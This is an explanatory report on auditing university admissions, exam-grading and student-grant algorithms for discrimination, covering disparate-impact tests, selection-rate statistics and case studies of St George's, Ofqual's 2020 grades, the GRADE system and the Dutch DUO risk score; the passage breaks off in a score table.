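# Auditing university admissions and scholarship algorithms for discrimination, and the case for continuous monitoring

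## What the tools decide and how discrimination is measured

Universities and student-finance agencies use software to rank applicants, score essays, set the size of aid offers and choose which grant holders to investigate. An automated decision tool is any such program, from a fixed points formula to a language model, whose output decides or influences who gets a place, who gets money or who is investigated. Auditing a tool for discrimination means measuring whether its results fall unequally on protected groups, then examining whether any inequality has a good reason. Protected groups are people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or disability. An institution can measure once on a single set of data, which is a one-off audit, or automatically and repeatedly while the tool is in use, with set thresholds for action, which is continuous monitoring.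 It can also publish an ethics statement, which declares principles for the use of AI but specifies no measurement. Whether monitoring could replace such statements depends a good deal on what can be measured.

### Where software enters

An American college may start collecting data on pupils before they apply, logging which recruitment events they attend and what share of its emails they open. A model built on past applicants later combines these records with school grades, test scores, home address and the family's financial-aid form to estimate the probability that an applicant will enrol. *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, from the research institute Brookings, put the number of institutions that buy such software at 700 or more in 2021. An input can act as a proxy, meaning that it is permitted but correlates with a protected characteristic. Brookings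 gives the example of college web pages that work badly for people with impaired vision. Applicants who struggle with the pages leave few traces in the data, and so appear uninterested in the college.

After a student applies, software may read the transcript. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout*, reported that Georgia Tech was introducing a tool for the transcripts of transfer students, which staff had until then entered course by course. Stony Brook University was testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters that would alert readers to details such as a death in the family.

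Ranking applicants may not require AI. According to the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, 88% of colleges use holistic review (a reader's judgement of the whole file) for at least some applicants, 38% use a formula for some, and 35% admit some automatically. Among public colleges that admit more than 40% of their applicants, 55% use a formula for some and 66% admit some automatically. An automatic-admission rule can be a simple calculation, and it alone decides the outcome for the applicants it covers.

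Language software has become most visible in essay review. At Virginia Tech, a model now supplies one of the two scores for each short essay and a human reader supplies the other. A second person steps in when the scores differ widely. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill received many complaints after its student newspaper reported that it was using AI to rate the grammar and style of applicants' essays. The California Institute of Technology has a chatbot interview applicants on video about research projects they submit, and faculty then watch the recording. Colleges told Gecker that people still make the decisions. That may well be true, but seeing a score can influence a reader. USC Rossier, the education school of the University of Southern California, also describes experiments at Georgia Tech in using machine learning to replicate admissions decisions.

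Once applicants are admitted, the enrolment model is used again. Financial-aid staff test how different scholarship amounts change the predicted probability of enrolling, then choose the set of offers with the best total result. At least one vendor also automates this search. Checks can follow years later, as when the Dutch student-finance agency scored grant holders for the risk that they were misusing their grants. Each stage has its own pool of people and its own result, so an auditor must first specify which stage the audit will test.

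### Two kinds of discrimination and the legal test

Any of these tools can discriminate in two legally distinct ways. Disparate treatment (direct discrimination in European law) means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, an essay scorer might give the same text a lower mark when the name at the top is Nigerian. Disparate impact (indirect discrimination in European law) means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. It can occur without intent, and even when the characteristic is not among the inputs. Kim (2017) points out in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that deleting race and sex from the data achieves little, because any sufficiently rich dataset probably contains proxies for them.

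The U.S. Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual* sets out the American test for disparate impact. Title VI is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes with federal funding. The test has three steps:

1. Disparity: does the harm done by the rule fall disproportionately on one group?
2. Justification: does the institution have a substantial, legitimate reason for the rule, and does the rule demonstrably serve it?
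3. Less discriminatory alternative: would another rule or model achieve the same purpose with a smaller disparity? If so, the rule is unlawful even where the justification is sound.

The disparity step does not depend on who is at fault. If a high-school diploma requirement excludes more Black applicants than white ones, the institution cannot defend itself by arguing that it did not cause the difference in graduation rates.

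New York's merit scholarships were challenged under Title IX, the parallel statute on sex discrimination. Up to 1987 the state awarded its Regents scholarships, and the more valuable and selective Empire State scholarships, on SAT scores alone. Young women made up about 54% of applicants but won 43% of the Regents awards and 28% of the Empire awards. In 1988 the state gave school grades equal weight with the SAT, and the women's shares rose to 49% and 38%. When the experiment lapsed, the state went back to the SAT alone. In *Sharif by Salahuddin v. New York State Educ. Dept* (1989), the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, found unlawful discrimination and barred the state from using the SAT as the only criterion. The state's justification was weak, because the scholarships were meant to reward achievement in high school and nobody had validated the SAT as a measure of that. The state had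 also already used an alternative for a year, though it was flawed because some schools reported grades weighted for course difficulty and others did not, and administrators accused one another of cheating.

The test has since lost much of its federal backing. A 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private individuals from suing under the Title VI impact rules, which left enforcement to the agencies. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Education removed the test from its own Title VI rules. The measurements still have some legal use because an unequal effect may also serve as evidence of intent to discriminate, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in its manual.

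### Rates, ratios and chance

The basic quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who receive a given outcome.

selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

With two groups, call the rates *a* and *b*, where *a* is the higher. An auditor can subtract one from the other or divide:

difference in rates = *a* − *b*

impact ratio = *b* ÷ *a*

The impact ratio is thus a group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, and a ratio of 1 means equality. Neither figure takes any account of luck. For that, auditors use the two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance alone would typically produce:

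*z* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*) ]

Here *n* and *m* are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If group membership had no bearing on the result, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty, so 1.96 is a common threshold for statistical significance. Some courts have looked for two or three standard deviations instead.

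Suppose a university has 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B, and admits 180 and 80 of them. The admission rates are 30% and 20%, so the difference is ten percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.67. The university admitted 260 of 1,000 applicants overall, so *p* is 0.26, the standard error of the difference is 0.028, and *z* is about 3.5. If both groups had the same chance of admission, a gap at least this large would occur by chance roughly once in 2,400 times.

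A scholarship might have 30 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, and give awards to 9 and 4 of them. The rates are again 30% and 20%, with a ratio of 0.67, but the square root is now 0.127 and *z* is about 0.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than four times in ten, and two more awards to group B would have closed it. Nobody can tell bias from chance on these figures. A low *z* in a small pool does not show that the tool is fair, because a formula as lopsided as the university's could have produced these awards as easily as a fair one.

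| | University intake | Small scholarship | Very large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, A and B | 600 and 400 | 30 and 20 | 30,000 and 30,000 |
| Selected, A and B | 180 and 80 | 9 and 4 | 9,000 and 8,700 |
| Selection rates | 30% and 20% | 30% and 20% | 30% and 29% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| *z* | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

The right-hand column has the opposite problem. With 60,000 applicants, about the number Virginia Tech now receives in a year, a gap of one percentage point is statistically significant, but auditors still have to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

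Courts have faced the small-sample problem. In one employment case that the U.S. Department of Justice cites, 6 of the 38 applicants were women, and they received 2 of the 15 interviews. The court would not infer a disparate impact, because one more interview for a woman would have given women a higher interview rate than men.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual threshold for judging the size of a gap comes from employment. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, American agencies treat a selection rate for one group that is four-fifths or less of another's (an impact ratio of 0.8 or lower) as evidence of disparate impact. The university and the small scholarship both have ratios below 0.8, while the very large pool's ratio is well above it.

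The U.S. Department of Justice calls it a rule of thumb and gives examples of courts departing from it. One court found overwhelming statistical evidence of a disparate impact even though Black candidates met a test requirement at 82.3% of the white rate, while another found no problem at 93%. For high-stakes tests in education, the Education Department's guidance relied on statistical significance rather than a fixed ratio. The guidelines may not last. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review.

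The rule is still useful for rough sorting. The New York scholarship figures give only shares of winners, but women were 54% of applicants, so the ratios can be calculated. When awards were based on SAT scores alone, women won Regents scholarships at about 0.64 times the rate of men. Including grades raised the ratio to 0.82, just over the rule's threshold. For the Empire scholarships, including grades raised the ratio from 0.33 to 0.52, so the less discriminatory alternative narrowed the gap but left it very wide.

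The ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the university example, the admission rates give 0.67, but the rejection rates are 70% and 80%, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.88, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Checking the ratio only at each stage can also miss a disparity that builds up across stages. In *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Brookings warns that small biases in successive hiring tools could add up to something larger. The same can happen in admissions. If group B gets through a transcript screen, an essay score and a final ranking at 0.9 times group A's rate each time, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.73, which fails it.

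The manual generally recommends comparing the people who enter a process with the people who come out of it, so the right base for an admissions formula is the applicant pool, not the population of the state. When parents challenged California's use of IQ tests to place children in non-academic classes, the base was every child who took the test. The manual allows an exception where the rule itself has discouraged people from applying. This matters for recruitment software because if a model steers brochures and phone calls away from certain pupils, they may never apply, and selection rates among the remaining applicants can look even. The manual also warns against combining groups whose positions differ, since a high rate for one can hide a low rate for another.

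### Measures that need a later outcome

Selection rates don't account for how qualified applicants were. Other measures do, by comparing the tool's output with later outcomes, such as graduation. The false negative rate is the share rejected among applicants who would have succeeded, and the false positive rate is the share admitted among those who would not have. A tool has equal error rates if both rates are the same across groups. Predictive value is the share of admitted applicants who go on to succeed.

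A tool can do badly on such measures in ways that selection rates would not reveal. In the New York case, the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, recorded that both sides agreed the SAT underpredicted women's first-year college grades and overpredicted men's. More recently, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, modelled college success with the kinds of data colleges commonly use, taken from a nationally representative American survey, the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002. The predictions were less accurate for students from racially minoritised groups, and the standard techniques for correcting bias generally failed to remove the difference.

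Broussard (2023), a researcher who has worked on algorithm audits, counts about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and argues that an auditor has to choose one for each kind of tool. The choice is necessary because the definitions conflict, as a small example can show. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants from each of two groups, 60 in group A and 30 in group B would graduate if admitted. In both groups, the tool admits 80% of those who would graduate and 20% of those who would not.

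| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would graduate, and number admitted | 60, of whom 48 | 30, of whom 24 |
| Would not graduate, and number admitted | 40, of whom 8 | 70, of whom 14 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% |
| Predictive value | 86% | 63% |

The error rates are identical and the impact ratio is 0.68, well below four-fifths. To equalise the selection rates without changing the total, the university would have to admit 47 from each group, nine fewer from A and nine more from B. The error rates would then come apart. This is not an accident of the numbers chosen. Write *g* for the share of a group who would graduate, *t* for the share of those whom the tool admits, and *f* for the share of the others whom it admits. Then

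selection rate = *f* + *g*(*t* − *f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *g* differs, the selection rates must also differ. The only exception is when *t* equals *f*, which means the tool sorts no better than a lottery.

Predictive value adds a further conflict. Kim, drawing on research into criminal risk scores, reports that equal predictive accuracy, equal false positives and equal false negatives cannot all be achieved together where the underlying rates differ. This is true of any tool that makes mistakes. Kim also says that meeting any one of these conditions rules out both of the others, which is too strong, since both error rates are equal in the table.

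Whether a student would graduate, *g*, depends on the money, teaching and peers that the university provides, so it would be a mistake to treat *g* as fixed. Kim makes this argument about hiring, where women may perform less well in a field because they lack mentors there or face harassment. An auditor who requires equal error rates in predicting *g* takes the existing conditions as the standard.

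A more basic obstacle is that an admissions office learns what becomes of the students it admitted, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done there. In the example, it would observe 48 graduates among 56 students from group A and 24 among 38 from group B. It could not identify the 12 people in group A and the 6 in group B whom it wrongly turned away, so it could calculate neither the false negative rate nor the false positive rate. It could calculate the graduation rates of admitted students, 86% for group A and 63% for group B, which make the tool look too generous to group B. A well-meaning office might then raise the admission threshold for that group, although the tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both.

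One way round this is to admit a few people whom the tool would reject, chosen at random, and see how they get on. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues suggested this for hiring tools, but Kim is doubtful for three reasons. Employers and lenders would have to take on people their own model advises against. The supervisors who assess performance must not know who was chosen at random. Most importantly, if the measure of success is biased, collecting more cases reproduces the bias. For a university with few places the first objection looks serious, although a lottery among applicants close to the cut-off would be less risky than one across the whole pool. Surveys such as the one Gándara and colleagues used cover more than one college's students, but studies based on them test a model built for research, and the tool a college has bought may behave differently.

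### What an auditor needs to see

An outcome audit uses records of each applicant's group and result. It is the direct way to detect disparate impact, and auditors can do it without access to the code. Getting data on group membership is often the hard part. Kim notes that enforcing non-discrimination beyond simple blindness to protected characteristics will often require institutions to collect and use data on those characteristics, which they may prefer not to hold. An outcome audit also does not establish why a disparity arose.

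To find that out, an auditor has to examine the model itself: its inputs, training data, code and behaviour on test cases. Brookings argues that this requires unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models, and compares two audits of hiring software to show why access matters. When the vendor HireVue hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, the auditors read documentation for a single assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but analysed no data. Researchers from Northeastern University, working with the vendor Pymetrics, obtained documentation, data and source code, examined seven models, and created synthetic data to stress-test the code. Both audits concluded that the software met the legal standard, but only the Northeastern researchers had tested the software. Kroll and colleagues point out that even full access has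 limits, because reading source code may not reveal what a program does and nobody can try every possible input. Kim, responding to their paper, argues that the causes of bias often lie outside the code anyway, in the social processes that generate the data, so someone must look at the results.

A paired test needs the least access. The tester submits applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the name, and compares the results. Social scientists have long used this method on employers and car dealers, and an outsider can use it on any tool that accepts submissions. It is good at catching disparate treatment but nearly useless against disparate impact. For example, New York's scholarship formula would have produced the same result for a boy and a girl with the same SAT score every time, even in a year when boys won 72% of the top awards.

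Outsiders usually have little choice of method. Broussard distinguishes internal audits, in which the organisation answers the auditor's questions, from external ones by journalists, lawyers or watchdog groups, who have no access to code or trade secrets. A state attorney general can subpoena this information. New York City set up a task force of well-known experts to oversee its algorithms, but one member said it never received details of how even the simplest ones worked.

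Scholars also disagree about what an institution may do after an audit finds a disparate impact. Kroll and colleagues suggest that *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision, may bar it from correcting the algorithm. Kim reads the case more narrowly. The employer in *Ricci* had taken an adverse action against identifiable people because of race, and on Kim's reading the ruling leaves institutions free to revise their selection methods for the future. A university could then change its formula for next year's applicants, but it would have a much weaker legal case for withdrawing some offers it had already made to reduce the disparity.

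## Three early systems, tested afterwards, beforehand and not at all

Three early systems differed in when, or whether, anyone made these measurements. St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a screening program for about four years before anyone outside examined it. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, checked its algorithm's grades for group differences before releasing them in 2020, but still withdrew them within days. The computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin scored doctoral applicants for seven years and seems never to have compared the scores across groups. The makers of all three systems wanted to reproduce past results, so they mostly tested how well the systems did that.

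### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that about a quarter of applicants got an interview, and roughly 70% of those got an offer. Most applicants were therefore rejected at the first reading of their forms. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, wrote a program to do this first reading, hoping to save time and make the grading more consistent.

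Franglen studied how the assessors chose applicants, then kept adjusting the program until its gradings resembled theirs. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports 90 to 95% agreement, while Lowry and Macpherson call the result a correlation, which is a different measure. The administrators took the match as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

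Legal scholars now cite the case as an early example of biased training data, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) identifies that data as the admission files of earlier years. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), citing the official investigation, instead reports that Franglen adjusted the program by hand and included negative weights for "female" and "non-Caucasian". The difference is large for an auditor, because a machine-learning model may spread such an effect over dozens of inputs, whereas anyone who opened this program could read the weights.

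The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the effect by accident in November 1986. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls passing an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19, and as female and non-Caucasian, which gave 37. Because higher scores were worse, the applicant would have been interviewed in the first case and rejected in the second.

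This was a paired test, and it took a few minutes. It changed two details at once, so the scores alone could not separate the effect of race from that of sex, but Evans said that race counted for much more. The 18-point gap also equals the sum of the two weights that IEEE Spectrum gives.

People inside the school had earlier chances to stop the program. A senior committee reviewed it before adoption and, by Collier's account, saw nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff noticed the rules on names and birthplaces during a later internal review. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In 1984 Evans raised the problem with a manager, who told him to keep it confidential, partly so Collier would not hear of it.

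Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, which investigated breaches of the Race Relations Act. The Commission found in 1988 that the school had practised racial and sexual discrimination. This was disparate treatment, because race and sex were inputs. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. If the upper estimate held for all four years, about 240 people would have lost an interview. The Commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school, which had cooperated fully. St George's tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three of them.

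Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. Its match with the assessors is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If 90 to 95% was a rate of agreement, the program's decisions differed from the assessors' for 100 to 200 of every 2,000 applicants, which is more than the 60 at issue. The program could have been somewhat harsher or milder on women and minorities than the assessors were and still have matched them that well. But the school had clearly treated agreement with its selectors as a test of quality without checking the selectors' own judgments.

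About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's also looked good from outside. Judging whether its selection was fair required the share among applicants too, which nobody could calculate because the application form did not ask about race. The Commission recommended adding the question. It also recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what any program they use contains, and that no one person have sole responsibility for a stage of the process. Lowry and Macpherson called for continuous monitoring in 1988, writing that once the form asked about race, somebody would have to monitor acceptance rates. They suggested the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator.

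### England's exam grades in 2020

Ofqual had a harder problem, because it had no exam results to work from in 2020. The government cancelled the summer exams on 18 March because of the pandemic. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) records that students were instead to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. Most university offers in England are conditional on grades in A-levels, the exams taken at about 18. Ofqual expected teachers to judge these grades generously and to differ from one another, so it decided to standardise their judgements.

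The method appears in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For a class of ordinary size it worked as follows:

1. For each subject, the school submitted a predicted grade for every student, the centre assessment grade. It also ranked the students from strongest to weakest.
2. Ofqual's model took the share of each grade that the school's earlier students had received in the subject, typically from 2017 to 2019.
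3. The model adjusted these shares if the 2020 students had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams, chiefly the GCSEs taken at about 16.
4. Exam boards handed out the resulting grades down the school's ranking.
5. A final adjustment kept the national results close to those of previous years.

For each grade, steps 2 and 3 come down to one line:

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's past students who got the grade. *q* is the share of the 2020 students expected to get it, based on how students nationally with similar earlier results had done, and *p* is the same figure for the past students. *r* is the proportion of the 2020 students whose earlier results were available. *P* is the share of the 2020 class that would get the grade.

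Take an invented class of 20, with earlier results on record for everyone (*r* = 1) and slightly stronger than its predecessors. Leaving aside the national adjustment and rounding to whole students gives this:

| Grade | Past share (*C*) | Adjustment (*q* − *p*) | New share (*P*) | Places in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +2 | 2% | none |
| A | 10% | +3 | 13% | 1 to 3 |
| B | 25% | +5 | 30% | 4 to 9 |
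| C | 35% | −2 | 33% | 10 to 16 |
| D | 20% | −5 | 15% | 17 to 19 |
| E | 5% | −2 | 3% | none |
| U (fail) | 5% | −1 | 4% | 20 |

The best student cannot get an A*, however good, because nobody at the school had got one in the previous three years and the adjustment adds less than half a student at that grade. The student ranked last fails even if the teachers predicted a C, because the calculation does not use predicted grades.

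Teachers' predicted grades did count in small classes, where a few past results are a poor guide to how the next student will do. If a school had five or fewer students in a subject, its predictions stood. Between five and fifteen, the model blended predictions and statistics, giving the predictions less weight as the class grew. The measure of class size also took earlier years' entries into account. This was a sensible statistical precaution, but its effect was uneven. Teachers' predictions were generous on the whole, so students in small classes tended to benefit. Small classes are more common in private schools and in subjects such as Latin and music, while large colleges hardly ever had classes small enough to qualify.

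The results by type of school fit this pattern. At independent (fee-paying) schools, the share of A-level entries graded A or higher rose from 43.9% in 2019 to 48.6%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. At comprehensives, which are ordinary state secondaries, it rose from 19.8% to 21.8%, a gain of 2.0 points. At sixth-form and further education colleges, it rose by only 0.3 points. Critics focused on the gap between independent schools and comprehensives, but in relative terms their gains were similar, at about 11% and 10%. The colleges gained much less than both on either measure.

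### How the grades passed an equality test

Ofqual had looked for discrimination before results day, 13 August. It compared gaps in attainment by sex, ethnicity, disability and deprivation with those of earlier years, and concluded that the process had introduced no bias. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the algorithm had lowered teachers' predictions by similar amounts across socio-economic groups overall. The reductions were larger for better-off students at A and A*, and for poorer students at lower grades.

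The analysis seems to have been sound within its limits, and later work supports it. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* reports that the algorithm's results would have followed the established relationships between student characteristics and grades more closely than the grades students finally received, though the differences were small. The gap between the sexes changed in line with an existing trend whichever set of grades Ofqual (2020) used.

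Yet a group's average grade can be right even when many of its members have the wrong grade. Imagine 100 students from one ethnic group. The algorithm marks 30 of them a grade too low, because they are stronger than earlier students at their schools, and 30 a grade too high, because they are weaker. The other 40 get the grade they would have earned. The group's average is still exactly right, although 60 students have the wrong grade. If every other group has the same mixture, comparing the groups will show no difference. The 30 students marked too low may have lost university places as a result, and other students' gains do not compensate them.

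The choice of benchmark made the test even easier to pass. Ofqual checked whether the gaps in 2020 differed from those of previous years. An algorithm that starts from each school's past grades will reproduce most of the past gaps, almost by construction. Such a test can detect a new disparity but not one carried over from earlier years. St George's had made a similar comparison in 1979, with its selectors as the benchmark.

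Missing data can also hide a gain. Ofqual measured deprivation by neighbourhood, using a national pupil database, but had no measure for some students. Schools Week reports that about 6,300 GCSE entries by pupils with low earlier results and unknown socio-economic status may have received disproportionately overestimated grades. The pattern was as noticeable in the teachers' grades as in the algorithm's. Most of these pupils were at independent schools, and comparing rich and poor neighbourhoods would miss them.

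### The withdrawal

Scotland had already abandoned its own standardised grades on 11 August. Two days later, nearly 40% of A-level results in England were lower than teachers had predicted. On the day that Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, initially ruled out any change, Ofqual published guidance on using mock exam grades in appeals and withdrew it within hours, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. The government and Ofqual dropped the algorithm's grades on 17 August. Students kept the higher of their predicted and calculated grades, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) states. EdCentral reported that the share of top A-level grades rose by ten percentage points and thousands more students secured university places.

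The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that Ofqual knew by May 2020 of a risk of "widespread dissatisfaction" with the results, according to Tes. Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools, told the Covid inquiry he had warned Williamson that nobody could model the grades accurately and that trying would be seriously unfair to hundreds of thousands of young people. Coles said Williamson replied that this might be right but it was too late. Williamson told the inquiry he did not recall saying so, Tes reported, but said there had been too much "groupthink" about standardisation. Comparing group averages could not have answered Coles's objection, which was about unfairness to individuals.

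### GRADE at the University of Texas

By the time GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator) came into use, computer scientists no longer had to imitate selectors' decisions by hand. The system used machine learning to estimate how likely the computer science department's admissions committee was to accept each doctoral applicant. Applications had almost tripled since the early 1990s, when the department began giving every file at least two full reviews, and doing so at the new volume would have taken an estimated 700 hours of faculty time (Waters and Miikkulainen, *GRADE*, 2013).

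Waters and Miikkulainen trained the model on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each with the committee's decision. They converted every file into 427 numerical features covering grades, test scores, research area, preferred adviser, previous universities and the vocabulary of recommendation letters. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is *s*, then

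probability of admission = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

Training means finding weights that fit the past decisions. The method, L1-regularised logistic regression, also penalises each weight in proportion to its size, so features that add little end up with a weight of exactly zero. Only 58 of the 427 features kept a non-zero weight. High undergraduate grades and a high score on the quantitative part of the GRE, a standard American test for graduate admission, helped an applicant. Letters containing "best", "award" and "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection.

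The applicant's last university was among the strongest features in the model, which scored each university by how often the committee had admitted people from it. For a university with no record in the data, the model used the admission rate of universities that had sent one or two applicants. It also had a list of "elite" and "good" universities, compiled by surveying the department's faculty.

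In 2013 the department had 588 applicants. GRADE turned each probability into a score out of five, and the score determined how much attention a file received:

| Score | Applicants | What the reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Check the score |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or lower | 413 | Check the score |

A full review took about 20 minutes, and checking a GRADE score took about a fifth of that. Reviewers were to look for things the model lacked, such as publications, awards and an unusual home institution. They had to do a full review only if they disagreed with the score, so agreeing with GRADE was less work, quite apart from any influence the score had on their judgement. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed in 2020 that knowing the algorithm's score would inevitably affect how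 a reader saw the file.

Full reviews per applicant fell by 71% from 2011, and the estimated total time fell from 549 hours to 145. Some committee members ignored the instructions and did 150 extra reviews, none of which affected the outcome. GRADE predicted 87.1% of decisions correctly, but the committee rejected 84.4% of applicants, so predicting rejection for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. It was much better at identifying clear rejections than at sorting applicants in the middle. When GRADE and the reviewers disagreed, GRADE tended to score too low, and the largest gaps were among the files it scored lowest.

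### The zero weights

The developers made one check for bias, giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin as extra features. All three received a weight of zero, and Waters and Miikkulainen concluded that the department decided on academic merit. In The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), Miikkulainen said that the process had added no bias as far as they could measure. He said that few techniques had been available in 2013, when bias was not yet a mainstream topic in AI.

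The result is some evidence against the kind of discrimination found at St George's, where sex and race had large weights of their own. It is weaker evidence against small effects, because a feature's weight stays at zero unless including the feature improves the fit by more than the added penalty. In a sample of 1,467, accounting for a modest disadvantage to a small group might not improve the fit enough.

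Proxies are a bigger problem. Suppose a committee admits 30% of applicants from elite universities and 10% of the rest, regardless of group. Half of group A comes from elite universities, but only a fifth of group B does. The committee then admits 20% of group A and 14% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. Once the model includes the applicant's university, group membership adds nothing to the prediction, so its weight is zero. The experiment could not have detected this disparate impact with any sample size.

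Critics made much the same argument in 2020, saying that GRADE might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that letter writers describe women and men differently. They did not show that it had done so. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias then at Cornell University, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that there appeared to have been no effort to audit GRADE's effects, such as how scores differed across demographic groups. The developers had little technical excuse, because they had gender and ethnicity in a form they could feed to the model and could have compared selection rates with simple division. Twenty-five years earlier, the Commission for Racial Equality had asked for the data needed for that kind of comparison.

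The department and the university's graduate school gave different reasons for dropping GRADE. On 1 December 2020, while its creators were presenting the system online to Maryland's physicists, the department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out because such systems could encode bias. The graduate school then told Texas Standard that use had ended in early 2020 because changes in data and software had made the system hard to maintain. Both reasons may be true, but neither shows whether GRADE disadvantaged anyone, and that remains unknown.

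Roland Fryer, a Harvard professor, has argued for training the model on how students fare instead of having it imitate selectors. Boing Boing responded by citing the St George's case, but the comparison is poor because that program copied selectors' decisions and did not use student outcomes. Boing Boing's other objection, that grades and later earnings also reflect unequal schooling, is stronger.

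### What each date of testing could have caught

At St George's, a paired test in 1979 would have exposed the weights before the program rejected anyone. Franglen already had the applications and a working program, and only needed to change the name or sex on each application and run it again. In 1986 the same test could still prove discrimination, but by then most of the people affected had presumably gone elsewhere.

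Ofqual's test came early enough to prevent harm, and could have revealed a new gap between the sexes or between ethnic groups. Testing by class size and type of school before release could have revealed the advantage for students in small classes. Ofqual could also have counted the students in 2019 whose real grades were higher than the algorithm would have allowed at their school. It did try its candidate models on the 2019 results, but it ranked students by their actual exam marks, so the trial didn't account for any mistakes teachers would make in ranking them. No test could have shown which students got the wrong grade in 2020, because the exams never took place.

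GRADE ran alongside the normal process in 2012, with its scores hidden from reviewers. That was the best time to compare groups, because the scores had not yet influenced human judgements. But one season might not have provided enough data. If a fifth of the 588 applicants in 2013 were women, the difference would have been statistically significant only if their admission rate was about 10% or lower, against 17% for men. Pooling seven seasons of that size would have revealed a gap as small as 13% against 16%. An audit at launch could therefore have missed a disparity that yearly records would eventually have shown, though only after several classes of applicants had gone through the process.

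## The Dutch student-grant risk score

From 2012 to June 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), scored students who received the higher grant for living away from home, and used the scores to help choose whom to investigate for fraud. DUO did not use ethnicity in the score or even record it, but students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe, or with a parent who was) were several times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be picked for a home visit. The disparity was so large that one month's records could have revealed it, but nobody compared the two groups for more than ten years.

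### From score to home visit

Students who lived with their parents could get a larger grant by registering at an address where they did not live. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* gave the rates planned for higher education in 2023 as €275 a month for students living away from home and €110 for those living with their parents, a difference of almost €2,000 a year.

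DUO gave each recipient a score on a scale from 0 to 180, based mainly on type of education, age and the distance between the student's registered address and the parents'. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, set out the formula:

score = *e* × (*d* + *c*)

Here *e* is a factor for the type of education, from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education. The points for distance and age, *d*, run from 5 to 120, and generally rise the younger the student is and the closer the parents live. The last term, *c*, is a correction of up to 30 points based on age records and on how long the student had lived away from home. With no correction, a student aged 19 or 20 would score as follows:

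| Distance to parents | Vocational, levels 1–2 | Vocational, levels 3–4 | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 114 | 105 | 95 | 76 |
| 5 to 10 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 10 to 20 km | 48 | 44 | 40 | 32 |
| 20 to 50 km | 30 | 28 | 25 | 20 |
| Over 50 km | 24 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

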